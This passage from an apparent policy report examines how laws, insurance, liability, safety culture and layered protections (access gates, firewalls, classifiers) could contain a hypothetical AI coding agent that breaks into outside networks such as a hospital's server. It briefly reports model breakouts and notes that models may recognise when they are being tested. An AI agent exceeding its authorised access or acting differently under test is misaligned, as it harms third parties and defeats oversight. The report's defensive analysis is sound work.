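Legislators stress public accountability. SB 813's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, told CIO Dive that AI models need more oversight as the public learns about the risks. According to a California Legislature analysis of an early draft of AB 1405, the bill's author compared AI audits to financial audits, which make markets more transparent. That comparison overstates how mature AI auditing is, because auditors do not yet have shared standards for judging whether a model is safe, as they do for judging whether accounts are correct.

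According to the same analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechCA called the draft premature because it would require audits before there were comprehensive standards and qualified auditors. The software trade group BSA objected to SB 813 on similar grounds, pointing out that California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited.

The unsettled science of AI safety is a good reason not to let an audit certify that a model is safe. It is a much weaker reason to oppose incident reports, rights of access and checks on whether a developer followed its own rules, since none of these requires settled science. Auditors will also struggle to develop standards without access to real systems, which is a reason not to delay. Illinois's compromise of passing the audit requirement in 2026 and starting audits in 2028 seems reasonable, though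 2028 looks late given how quickly the models are changing.

### Which duties reach the coding agent

None of these laws requires a particular barrier around the agent, such as an access gate, and some may not apply to the agent's seller. SB 53, for example, places duties on the company that trained the model, so a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model may have none.

If the seller did train the model and is large enough, several duties apply before launch. In California, it must have a framework, describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy, and publish the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It must also give people a way to contact it, which would help the hospital technician who finds the agent inside the network. In the EU, it must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. This duty comes closest to requiring a control like the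 gate, but only where the agent could cause large-scale harm.

Incident reports and penalties apply only after something has gone wrong. An agent taking 10 actions a minute can take 43,200 actions in the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow for a report, and 216,000 in the 15 days that California allows. Reports and penalties can help prevent later breaches, but the developer needs its own controls to contain a breach in progress.

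The developer can make the law more useful by writing specific access and containment constraints into its published framework. The developer can then be penalized for breaking them, but the safety team also gains a strong argument when a manager wants to switch off the gate for an important customer.

It should also promise to notify the owner of any system the agent enters without authorisation. OpenAI has called for a legal duty to notify victims when a model breaks through another organisation's security, but its proposal covers only breaches during development or evaluation. The coding agent is most likely to reach a stranger's server while working for a customer, so the promise has to cover ordinary use.

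## Insurance and liability as controls

If the coding agent copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital may be able to sue the developer under ordinary liability law. An insurer that has agreed to pay the damages has a reason to check the firewall beforehand. Insurance can therefore act as a control, as long as the insurer stands to lose enough to make checking worthwhile.

### How an insurer could enforce the access constraint

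An insurer has the most power before it signs a policy. It can ask for network logs and test results, or hire a firm to attack the agent's workspace, and refuse cover if the results are poor. A developer that is refused cover can lose sales. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that large business customers practically require AI developers to carry general liability and cyber policies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a commercial interest in regulation by insurance, though the company didn't fund his research.

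The policy can also set conditions. Cyber insurers already require clients to use multi-factor authentication. The coding agent's insurer could likewise require that the outer firewall stays on and that a second person approves every new address.

Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters ask AI companies applying for insurance to provide evaluation results and describe their human oversight. These answers can become warranties, which are promises that let the insurer refuse a claim if they are false. This gives developers a good reason to answer accurately, but the insurer may not discover a false answer until after a break-in that harms, for example, a hospital. If the insurer then refuses to pay and the developer has little money, the hospital may get nothing.

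Insurers can reward better controls with lower premiums, but only if they can measure those controls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using scores from performance tests, because the record of past losses is short. A deductible, the part of each claim that the developer pays itself, gives the developer an incentive to prevent small break-ins too. The insurer can also exclude any model it hasn't examined, which gives the developer a reason to contact the insurer before switching models.

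An insurer with many clients can learn from failures that each client sees only once. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. They also want technical standards for AI agents, like the electrical standards from Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894.

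### Why the developer has to be liable

A company buys liability insurance because it might have to pay for somebody else's loss. If a developer's contracts shift that cost to customers, or if nobody can trace a break-in to the developer's AI agent, the developer's insurer has no money at stake and so no reason to inspect anything.

Under a negligence standard, the hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Trout points out that courts in practice compare a company's behaviour with industry practice. If no developer runs a second firewall, going without one may not count as negligent. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even prefer that no developer add one, because a higher standard at one developer could make the others liable.

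Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its agent causes, even if the developer was careful. This leaves less to argue about in court, so the insurer has more reason to spend money on preventing harm.

Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose a start-up has $50 million in assets and its agent could cause $5 billion of damage. Bankruptcy caps the start-up's loss at $50 million, so it has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. A legal duty to insure would force it to convince an insurer to cover it before it could operate.

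The largest developers can afford to do without an outside insurer. They can set aside their own money or create a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of an October 2025 *Financial Times* story, cites a source who said that OpenAI had discussed creating one. A captive can manage the money for claims, but it is unlikely to overrule its parent.

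### The market in 2026

Most insurance for AI failures comes from older policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times. The law firm Jones Day, in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), argues that many traditional policies should cover AI losses. Silent cover may compensate victims, but an insurer that hasn't noticed a risk won't inspect it or charge for it.

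Insurers are starting to exclude AI risks. In January, the company that writes standard policy forms for US insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest form for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, describes another form that excludes only personal and advertising injury and leaves physical harm covered.

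By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number as "in force" and reports that no state-approved product replaces the lost cover. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't add it to any policy, so the number is a poor guide to how many businesses have lost cover. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its own proposed exclusion.

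Brokers are resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest, told leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to seek coverage elsewhere. The company that writes the standard policy forms is considering exclusions for AI agents as well.

Some insurers sell AI-specific policies, but the limits are low. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Journal* that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. Policies can also be narrow. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude systems the client can't explain. If the coding agent broke into a stranger's server, an insurer could argue that it was no longer serving its declared purpose, which would leave its developer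 uncovered for the hazard the developer most needs to insure.

Little is public about the frontier developers' own insurance. The only public figure for the size of a developer's cover is about $300 million for OpenAI's emerging AI risks. It comes from unnamed sources in the October 2025 *Financial Times* story, as relayed by The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance also didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

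The *Journal* reports that insurers often run simulations before they sell AI policies, which amounts to an informal audit. But no frontier developer appears to have published its premium, its policy's safety conditions or the results of such tests. There is also no public example of a frontier developer whose cover depends on meeting a named technical standard. A safety case that relies on insurance should include the policy, because outsiders can't assume that it requires any safety measures.

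### A $100 billion loss and $1 billion of cover

Suppose a developer's agents have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. If the developer's insurance policy covers at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout is $1 million a year, so a premium based on that payout reflects only 1% of the expected cost. If the loss occurs, the developer's shareholders bear the other $99 billion until the company's assets run out, and victims and taxpayers bear the rest.

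Suppose that an independent firewall, with staff to run it, costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of the loss. It prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth the money. But it saves the insurer only $500,000, far too little to fund a discount that would pay for the firewall.

| Cover stops at | Insurer's expected yearly payout | Share of the risk | Insurer's saving from the firewall |
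| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $50,000 | 0.05% | $25,000 |
| $300 million | $300,000 | 0.3% | $150,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 1% | $500,000 |
| $2 billion | $2 million | 2% | $1 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 20% | $10 million |
| No limit | $100 million | 100% | $50 million |

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Even at that limit, the firewall costs twice as much as it saves the insurer.

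Real premiums can be much higher than these payouts, because no insurer would trust the figure of 1 in 1,000. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost roughly 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million a year for a $300 million policy. At premiums this high, a developer that could prove its safeguards worked might get a useful discount, but the insurer would need a reliable way to check them.

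Smaller accidents also give the insurer a reason to care about precautions. If a missing firewall leads to a $200 million break-in once every 20 years, a $1 billion policy covers each loss in full, at an expected cost to the insurer of $10 million a year. Insurance is therefore most useful against catastrophes that share a cause with smaller accidents, and much less useful against disasters that come without such warning, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon.

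Even a rich developer may need the insurer's encouragement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, enough in principle to pay for the $100 billion loss. In theory, its shareholders would bear the whole risk and should want the firewall. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a $100 billion loss could still ruin it. Its managers may also underestimate the danger. Trout argues that a young industry full of optimistic founders is likely to do so, and that an outside insurer could correct the mistake.

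### One flaw, thousands of claims

Insurers rely on most of their clients not having an accident in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies, each with a $50 million limit and a 1% chance of a full claim each year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $500 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If every client uses the same model and one flaw affects them all, the average is still ten claims a year, but all 1,000 claims arrive together in one year out of 100, and the insurer owes $50 billion that year.

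Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so it is realistic to worry that one failure could lead to claims from many companies at once. Aicentral reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon fears such a failure, though he has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of an upstream model provider for now. This should keep insurers solvent, but it leaves the agent's customers without cover for a fault in the model itself. They would have to recover their losses from the developer, whose own cover may be small.

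The US property and casualty industry as a whole could pay for a $100 billion loss. Trout puts the industry's capital at about $1.1 trillion, so the loss would use up roughly 9% of it. However, that capital also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes, and no insurer wants to risk a large share of its own capital on one AI company.

Insurers can't learn much about the odds of a loss from past claims. The length of task that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so a claim from last year involved a much weaker agent. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test each system. That is sensible, but an insurer can't tell any better than the developer whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

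### Whether insurers have made other industries safer

Insurance can make accidents more likely because people may take less care when someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of it in car insurance. But he also cites Jin and Vasserman, who found that US drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Those drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so a company reluctant to be monitored might improve less.

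In Trout's reading of the research on pollution, insurance sometimes increased small, frequent releases and at best reduced them slightly. It was more effective against catastrophic releases, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct, and those covering employment disputes mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits. Insurance policies can also discourage companies from recording their own incidents.

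Nuclear power is the most encouraging example of insurance as a safety control. American Nuclear Insurers covers only that industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and bases premiums partly on what its inspectors find. But reactors also have a strict public regulator, so their safety can't be attributed to the insurer alone.

Trout concludes that insurers try hardest when they specialise, have large sums at stake and serve a few big clients. Frontier AI has a few big clients, but the available cover is small. A reactor also changes little between inspections, while an AI developer may replace its model several times a year. The nuclear example shows that an insurer can do this kind of work, but AI insurers won't have a strong reason to do it until their market changes.

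### Ways to cover the other 99%

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for some of the uninsurable risk through the courts. Developers would face strict liability for advanced AI, plus punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of something much worse. In the example above, the policy doesn't cover $99 million of expected harm a year. If one such accident reaches court every two years, each judgment would need to add $198 million in punitive damages to account for that harm.

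This makes the developer pay before a catastrophe, while it still has money. But a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that didn't happen, using the same limited data that insurers struggle with. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss. If the hospital lost $5 million, $198 million would be about 40 times its loss.

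Trout would make insurance compulsory for the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and the policy couldn't exclude weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, wouldn't count. He thinks a broad requirement for about $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves.

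Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million in coverage, so he wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If the developers refused, the government would force insurers to pool the risk. In a mutual with six equal members, a $2 billion claim would cost each about $333 million, so each would have a reason to care about the others' firewalls. But the members are also rivals and may not want each other's engineers reading their logs, so the inspectors would need to be independent of all of them.

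Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can price one AI company's risk accurately. Trout concedes that this will be hard, but replies that insurers can impose conditions instead, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from expanding too fast. Such a premium is a weak control for the coding agent, because a charge per session gives the developer no reason to fix the firewall. Insurers would have to rely mostly on the conditions. In the running example, $2 billion of cover reflects only 2% of the risk, so the main benefit of Trout's plan is a specialist inspector that can refuse cover the developer is legally required to have.

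Another model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because insurers wouldn't cover nuclear plants on their own. The Act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and limits their total liability. At first, the government promised to pay some of the damages beyond that insurance. Congress later phased out this promise for large plants and made all their operators share any damages that exceed the private insurance.

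That arrangement spreads the cost over nearly 100 reactors. If six AI developers had to share the $99 billion left after a $1 billion policy, each would owe $16.5 billion. The richest might be able to pay, but a smaller one would probably fail, leaving the government to cover the rest. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest combining a mutual with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and with state backing for the largest losses.

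A limit on liability also weakens a developer's incentive to take care. Trout thinks a high limit would do little damage, because companies stop adding safeguards once their possible liability is large enough. He offers no evidence that this holds for AI developers, and a $20 billion limit would remove 80% of the expected cost in the example. State backing without inspection would be worse. Trout expects compensation funds financed by a flat tax, like the US fund for oil spills, to create the most moral hazard of any arrangement, because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. A government that backs AI developers should therefore keep the right to inspect their controls and charge more when those controls are poor.

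A government should decide the terms on which it would back AI insurance before an accident happens. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues warn that a similar withdrawal could turn $100 billion of direct AI damage into several trillion dollars of lost output. A government would then be under pressure to restore cover within days and would have little time to negotiate safety conditions.

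## Safety culture inside the developer

Auditors, regulators and insurers depend heavily on what a developer's own staff will tell them. Suppose an engineer notices that a coding agent's list of authorised systems has grown far too long. She may report it at once, or she may say nothing because she remembers what happened to the last person who delayed a launch. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that makes either speaking up or staying silent feel normal.

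Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, admits that the term has no universally accepted definition. He separates what people in an organisation believe from the practices and policies it has, and argues that practices are easier to change. They are also easier to check. An assessor can't inspect beliefs but can look for evidence on five questions:

- Does bad news reach the people who can act on it?
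- Who may stop a training run or hold up a release?
- What happens afterwards to the people who do?
- What do bonuses and deadlines reward?
- Do incidents change how people work?

### Fear as missing feedback

In STAMP, culture counts as a control because it influences what people do, much as a written procedure does. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) lists shared values alongside policies and procedures as indirect ways of controlling behaviour.

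Culture also affects how much managers hear about problems. The board of the coding agent's developer never looks at the network logs. It relies on reports from the safety team, which relies on reports from the operators. If operators expect blame, they report fewer problems, and the board sees the number of reported incidents fall. It may then approve a wider launch or cut the safety budget, which would be reasonable if there were actually fewer incidents.

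If a warning has to pass through four people to reach the board, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, the board hears roughly 41% of warnings (0.8⁴). If fear lowers each person's chance to 60%, the board hears only 13%. This assumes the four decisions are independent, but a manager who expects her boss to withhold a warning is less likely to send it. Giving the safety team a direct line to the board removes some of these steps.

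Dulac and colleagues describe how missing feedback contributed to a water contamination accident in Walkerton, Canada, in which 2,400 people fell ill and seven died. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the relevant ministries. The health minister had received no reports of a problem and thought the town's water was better than it was. The minister was uninformed because of a gap in the reporting rules, but a board can be just as badly informed when employees are afraid to report problems.

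Reason argues that only culture is widespread enough to open holes in every layer of the Swiss cheese model. That seems too strong, since a budget cut can also weaken many protections at once. He argues more convincingly that the important difference between organisations is how they handle weaknesses they already know about. Before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers had noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, but something else always seemed more pressing.

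### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit. Flammable material escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The plant had many technical protections. Leveson explains that the drum meant to catch an overflow was too small, and that alarms and level sensors weren't working because the company had deferred maintenance. The control panel gave operators inaccurate information. She connects these defects to the refinery's culture. Managers put short-term profit ahead of process safety, and every assessment of the culture found that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems upward. Company audits identified serious risks, but nobody intervened.

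The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes safety problems that company staff often didn't report or investigate. In the five years before the refinery explosion, the liquid in the tower involved rose above the range of its level instrument in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed out of range for over an hour. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look at the computer records that showed it. Of eight earlier incidents involving the overflow system, three appeared in no BP database, and the company investigated only two as safety incidents. The site's business plan for 2005 listed unreported incidents as a key risk and gave "fear of consequences" as the reason.

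Reporting must also have seemed pointless. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the actions from its process-safety investigations. When staff pointed out dangerous conditions, managers sometimes replied that "the unit cannot come down now".

A company's culture can leave safety equipment disabled without anyone deciding to switch it off. Managers postpone a repair because it would stop production. Operators learn to start the unit with a dead alarm, and after enough uneventful start-ups they no longer think it worth reporting, so managers have little evidence to justify replacing it. At BP's Texas City refinery, budget pressure contributed to several decisions not to replace the overflow system with a flare. After three major accidents in 2004, BP executives told the refinery to cut its capital spending for 2005 by another 25%. The safety reports to the executives and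 the board hadn't mentioned those accidents.

BP did measure safety, but it based its bonuses and plant goals on personal injuries such as falls. Before the explosion, the refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average, but that rate is a poor indicator of the risk of a tower overflowing. The coding agent's developer could make a similar mistake by rewarding managers for reducing offensive replies, since the number of those replies is a poor indicator of the risk of a break-in.

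BP "strongly disagreed" that it had an institutionalised culture of poor safety, according to Personnel Today. Hindsight can't explain all of the evidence, because the business plan and several critical audits date from before the accident. But it can make any company's files look damning, and the investigation doesn't show how many refineries with similar files never exploded.

### Getting people to report mistakes

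Reason describes what persuades airline staff to report near misses, drawing on the designers of two successful reporting systems. Reports are confidential and easy to file. The department that collects them cannot discipline anyone, and people who report soon hear what came of their reports. The most important factor is trust, which depends on how the company handles blame.

He rejects a blanket amnesty, because staff lose respect for a company that ignores reckless behaviour. He gives the example of three technicians who each miss a crack in an aircraft. The first uses the proper stand and bright lights. The second skips them to save effort and looks up from the ground with a flashlight. The third also uses a flashlight, but only because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights and the aircraft is about to leave. Only the second technician clearly deserves punishment, and the company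 is mainly responsible for the third technician's failure.

The same distinction applies to the coding agent's operators. An operator who misses a real alert among 60 false alarms has shown the developer that its alerts are badly tuned, while one who mutes the alerts to get a quiet night has been reckless. If the developer punishes both, it will probably stop hearing about badly tuned alerts.

### Whether good organisations can avoid accidents

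Sociologists disagree about how far an organisation can prevent accidents. Charles Perrow, who developed Normal Accident Theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such a system can interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and a change in one part affects others before operators can respond. Perrow thought extra safeguards could make accidents more likely because they add complexity. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

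Another group of researchers studied "high reliability organisations", including aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, which seemed to run dangerous operations with very few accidents. They credited these organisations with four habits:

- People agree that safety and performance both come first.
- Trained staff can act on their own in a crisis, within a clear chain of command.
- The organisation learns from near misses and imagined failures as well as accidents.
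- Important equipment and jobs have backups.

Dulac and colleagues think both sides are wrong. They find Perrow too pessimistic because he considers only backups as a way to improve safety. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material or loosen the connections between parts, which often makes a system simpler.

They object that the systems the high-reliability researchers studied were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. People in these organisations also know nearly everything technical about their work, and safety rarely conflicts with their main goal. NASA did not have these advantages with the Space Shuttle, which had just over 4,000 of the most critical components and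 flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI developer can become safe by copying an aircraft carrier. A frontier developer looks more like NASA, since it doesn't fully understand its models and has to meet commercial deadlines. But Dulac and colleagues are promoting STAMP as the alternative, and they don't give accident rates for the organisations they discuss. The dispute is also hard to settle because there is no agreed measure of coupling, so either side can explain away an awkward case by saying the system was more or less tightly coupled than it seemed.

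How tightly the coding agent's sessions are coupled is partly a design choice. Giving each session its own virtual machine and keys loosens the coupling, but all the sessions still run the same model, so Perrow's warning applies to any flaw in that model.

Aircraft carrier practice supports the rule that the coding agent's operator can suspend sessions alone but not restart them alone. Even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing, but people that junior can only decide to stop, not to go ahead. Dulac and colleagues warn that local decisions can be dangerous in tightly coupled systems, so the developer should test what happens to a customer's database if an operator suspends the agent halfway through changing it.

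Safety culture can also deteriorate after a good start. In Dulac and colleagues' account of the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia*, meeting one launch target raised expectations and pressure. Cuts to safety work didn't cause an accident for some time, so people gained false confidence and cut further. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months could easily follow the same path. Dulac and colleagues suggest having an outside body enforce safety standards, so managers can't keep cutting safety work whenever a deadline approaches.

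### Speaking up at AI developers

The clearest evidence that an AI developer discouraged criticism comes from OpenAI's exit agreements. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, putting at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

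OpenAI used its departing staff's money to discourage criticism, but the case doesn't show how many people kept quiet as a result. Agreements from 2024 are also weak evidence about the company's practice in 2026.

In a more recent case, which remains disputed, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company says her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accuses her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is on record, but retaliation is only an allegation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation, and that the remaining staff will notice this. They may well be right about the effect on staff, whatever the reason for the firing.

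In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon "correct" and wrote that AI could kill all humans. These are informed opinions about the companies' conduct, not findings that either broke a rule. They are also ambiguous evidence about Anthropic's culture. Coxon evidently didn't think staying would fix the problem, but Hubinger felt able to criticise his employer under his own name. An assessor shouldn't assume that a company is safer because it has no public critics.

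The record on learning from incidents is also mixed. OpenAI changed its practice after the Hugging Face break-in, but another of its models still reached the internet in September. Most of this information comes from OpenAI, so it covers the company's decisions better than how staff raised concerns or how managers treated them.

### What the law protects

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The engineer who maintains the coding agent's firewall might not be protected, although she may be the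 first to see it fail.

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger and reports that a developer has violated the law. Sayidali and colleagues object that it covers safety warnings only when the danger is catastrophic, but they leave out the second protection. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its own published framework. If that framework contains the access constraint, an eligible employee can report an unchecked address without having to show a catastrophic danger, such as a risk of 50 deaths.

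Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nothing illegal has happened. For example, Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government before the Hugging Face break-in. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill also covers former employees and contractors. Grassley tried to speed up its passage in late September, but it was still pending in November. A separate federal bill drafted by Anthropic would also require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

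New York's Attorney General has opened a confidential portal for workers at AI companies, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* explains. Tam's *United States* describes a Connecticut law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice are asked to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter's examples include anonymous staff surveys, reporting channels that people actually use, and no retaliation against staff who inform the authorities.

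These protections matter most once the relationship between employee and employer has broken down. To get early warnings, a developer still has to make it normal and safe for employees to tell a manager that the firewall is failing.

### Indicators for the coding agent

Any measure of safety culture can become a target that people meet at the expense of safety. Reason recounts that the Royal Navy in the mid-nineteenth century promoted captains for how brightly their ships shone, and that crews polished the watertight doors until they no longer kept out water. An assessor of the coding agent should therefore request evidence that is hard to embellish, and check each item against another source.

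| What to request | How the developer could game it | A useful check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The share of access violations in the network logs that staff also reported | File automatic reports that nobody reads, or define "violation" narrowly | Choose incidents from the raw logs and ask who acted on them |
| Every suspended session and delayed launch, with the later pay and role of whoever ordered it | Stage a few harmless stops, or wait a year before punishing someone | Interview those people, including any who have left |
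| Bonus terms and launch deadlines for senior managers | Add a safety target that everyone meets, such as completing a training course | Ask whether anyone has ever lost money over safety |
| Exit and confidentiality agreements | Show a harmless template and keep stricter terms in separate contracts | Ask former staff what they signed |
| Repairs promised after incidents, with completion dates | Close the easy ones first, or relabel a hard one as an "accepted risk" | Repeat the original failure and see whether the repair stops it |
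| An anonymous survey on whether staff feel safe raising concerns | Coach the staff, or survey teams so small that managers can guess who answered | Have an outsider run it and publish the response rate |

The first indicator is the most useful because it separates the number of problems from people's willingness to report them. Suppose the logs record 40 violations in one year and staff report 10 of them, or 25%. The next year, the logs record 30 and staff report 24, or 80%. A manager who sees only the reports will think violations have more than doubled, when they have fallen by a quarter. If her bonus depends on fewer reports, she has a reason to discourage the increase in reporting that made the developer safer.

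The assessor should choose whom to interview, and the developer should release those people from any confidentiality terms that would stop them from answering.

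## Estimating the joint strength of several layers

Suppose the coding agent's developer has an access gate, a firewall and a classifier that checks each command against the list of authorised systems. To decide whether these are enough, the developer has to estimate how often a forbidden connection would get past all three. Such estimates are rare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on whether the layers fail in the same cases.

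### Multiplying the miss rates

A protection's miss rate is the share of forbidden actions that it fails to stop. Suppose the gate, the firewall and the classifier each miss 10%. Out of 1,000 forbidden connections, the gate lets through 100. If the three protections' misses are independent, the firewall lets through 10 of those 100, and the classifier lets through one of those 10. The combined miss rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

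*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, does the same calculation with four layers. It multiplies estimated miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% to get a combined miss rate of 0.045%. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the layers fail independently, which is an idealisation. If one cause defeated all four layers in just 0.5% of attacks, more than ten times as many attacks would succeed.

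### One cause that defeats every layer

All three of the coding agent's protections rely on the same list of authorised systems. If someone adds a hospital's server to the list by mistake, all three will let the agent connect to it, however well each one works. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose that wrong entries account for 1% of forbidden connections, and that each protection independently misses 9% of the rest. Each protection's own miss rate is still about 10%, so testing them one at a time would give almost the same results as before. But the combined miss rate is now:

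1% + 99% × 0.09³ ≈ 1.07%

This is more than ten times the earlier figure. A fourth protection that uses the same list lowers it only to about 1.01%, and adding more of them can't bring it below 1%.

| Number of protections | Combined miss rate if independent | Combined miss rate with the shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.80% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
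| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

Correcting the list helps much more. If a second person checks new entries and catches half of the wrong ones, the shared cause falls to 0.5%, and the original three protections let through about 0.57%.

This calculation is a version of the beta-factor model, which engineers use for redundant equipment. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model comes from Fleming and is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model splits each component's failure rate into independent failures and failures from events that disable the whole group. Beta is the fraction of the total rate that comes from these shared events. In the example, the shared cause accounts for one percentage point of each protection's 10% failure rate, so beta is about 10%.

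If each of n components misses a fraction p of cases, together they miss approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding components shrinks only the second term. Beta is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher if the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Even a beta of 1% would roughly double the 0.1% in the first example.

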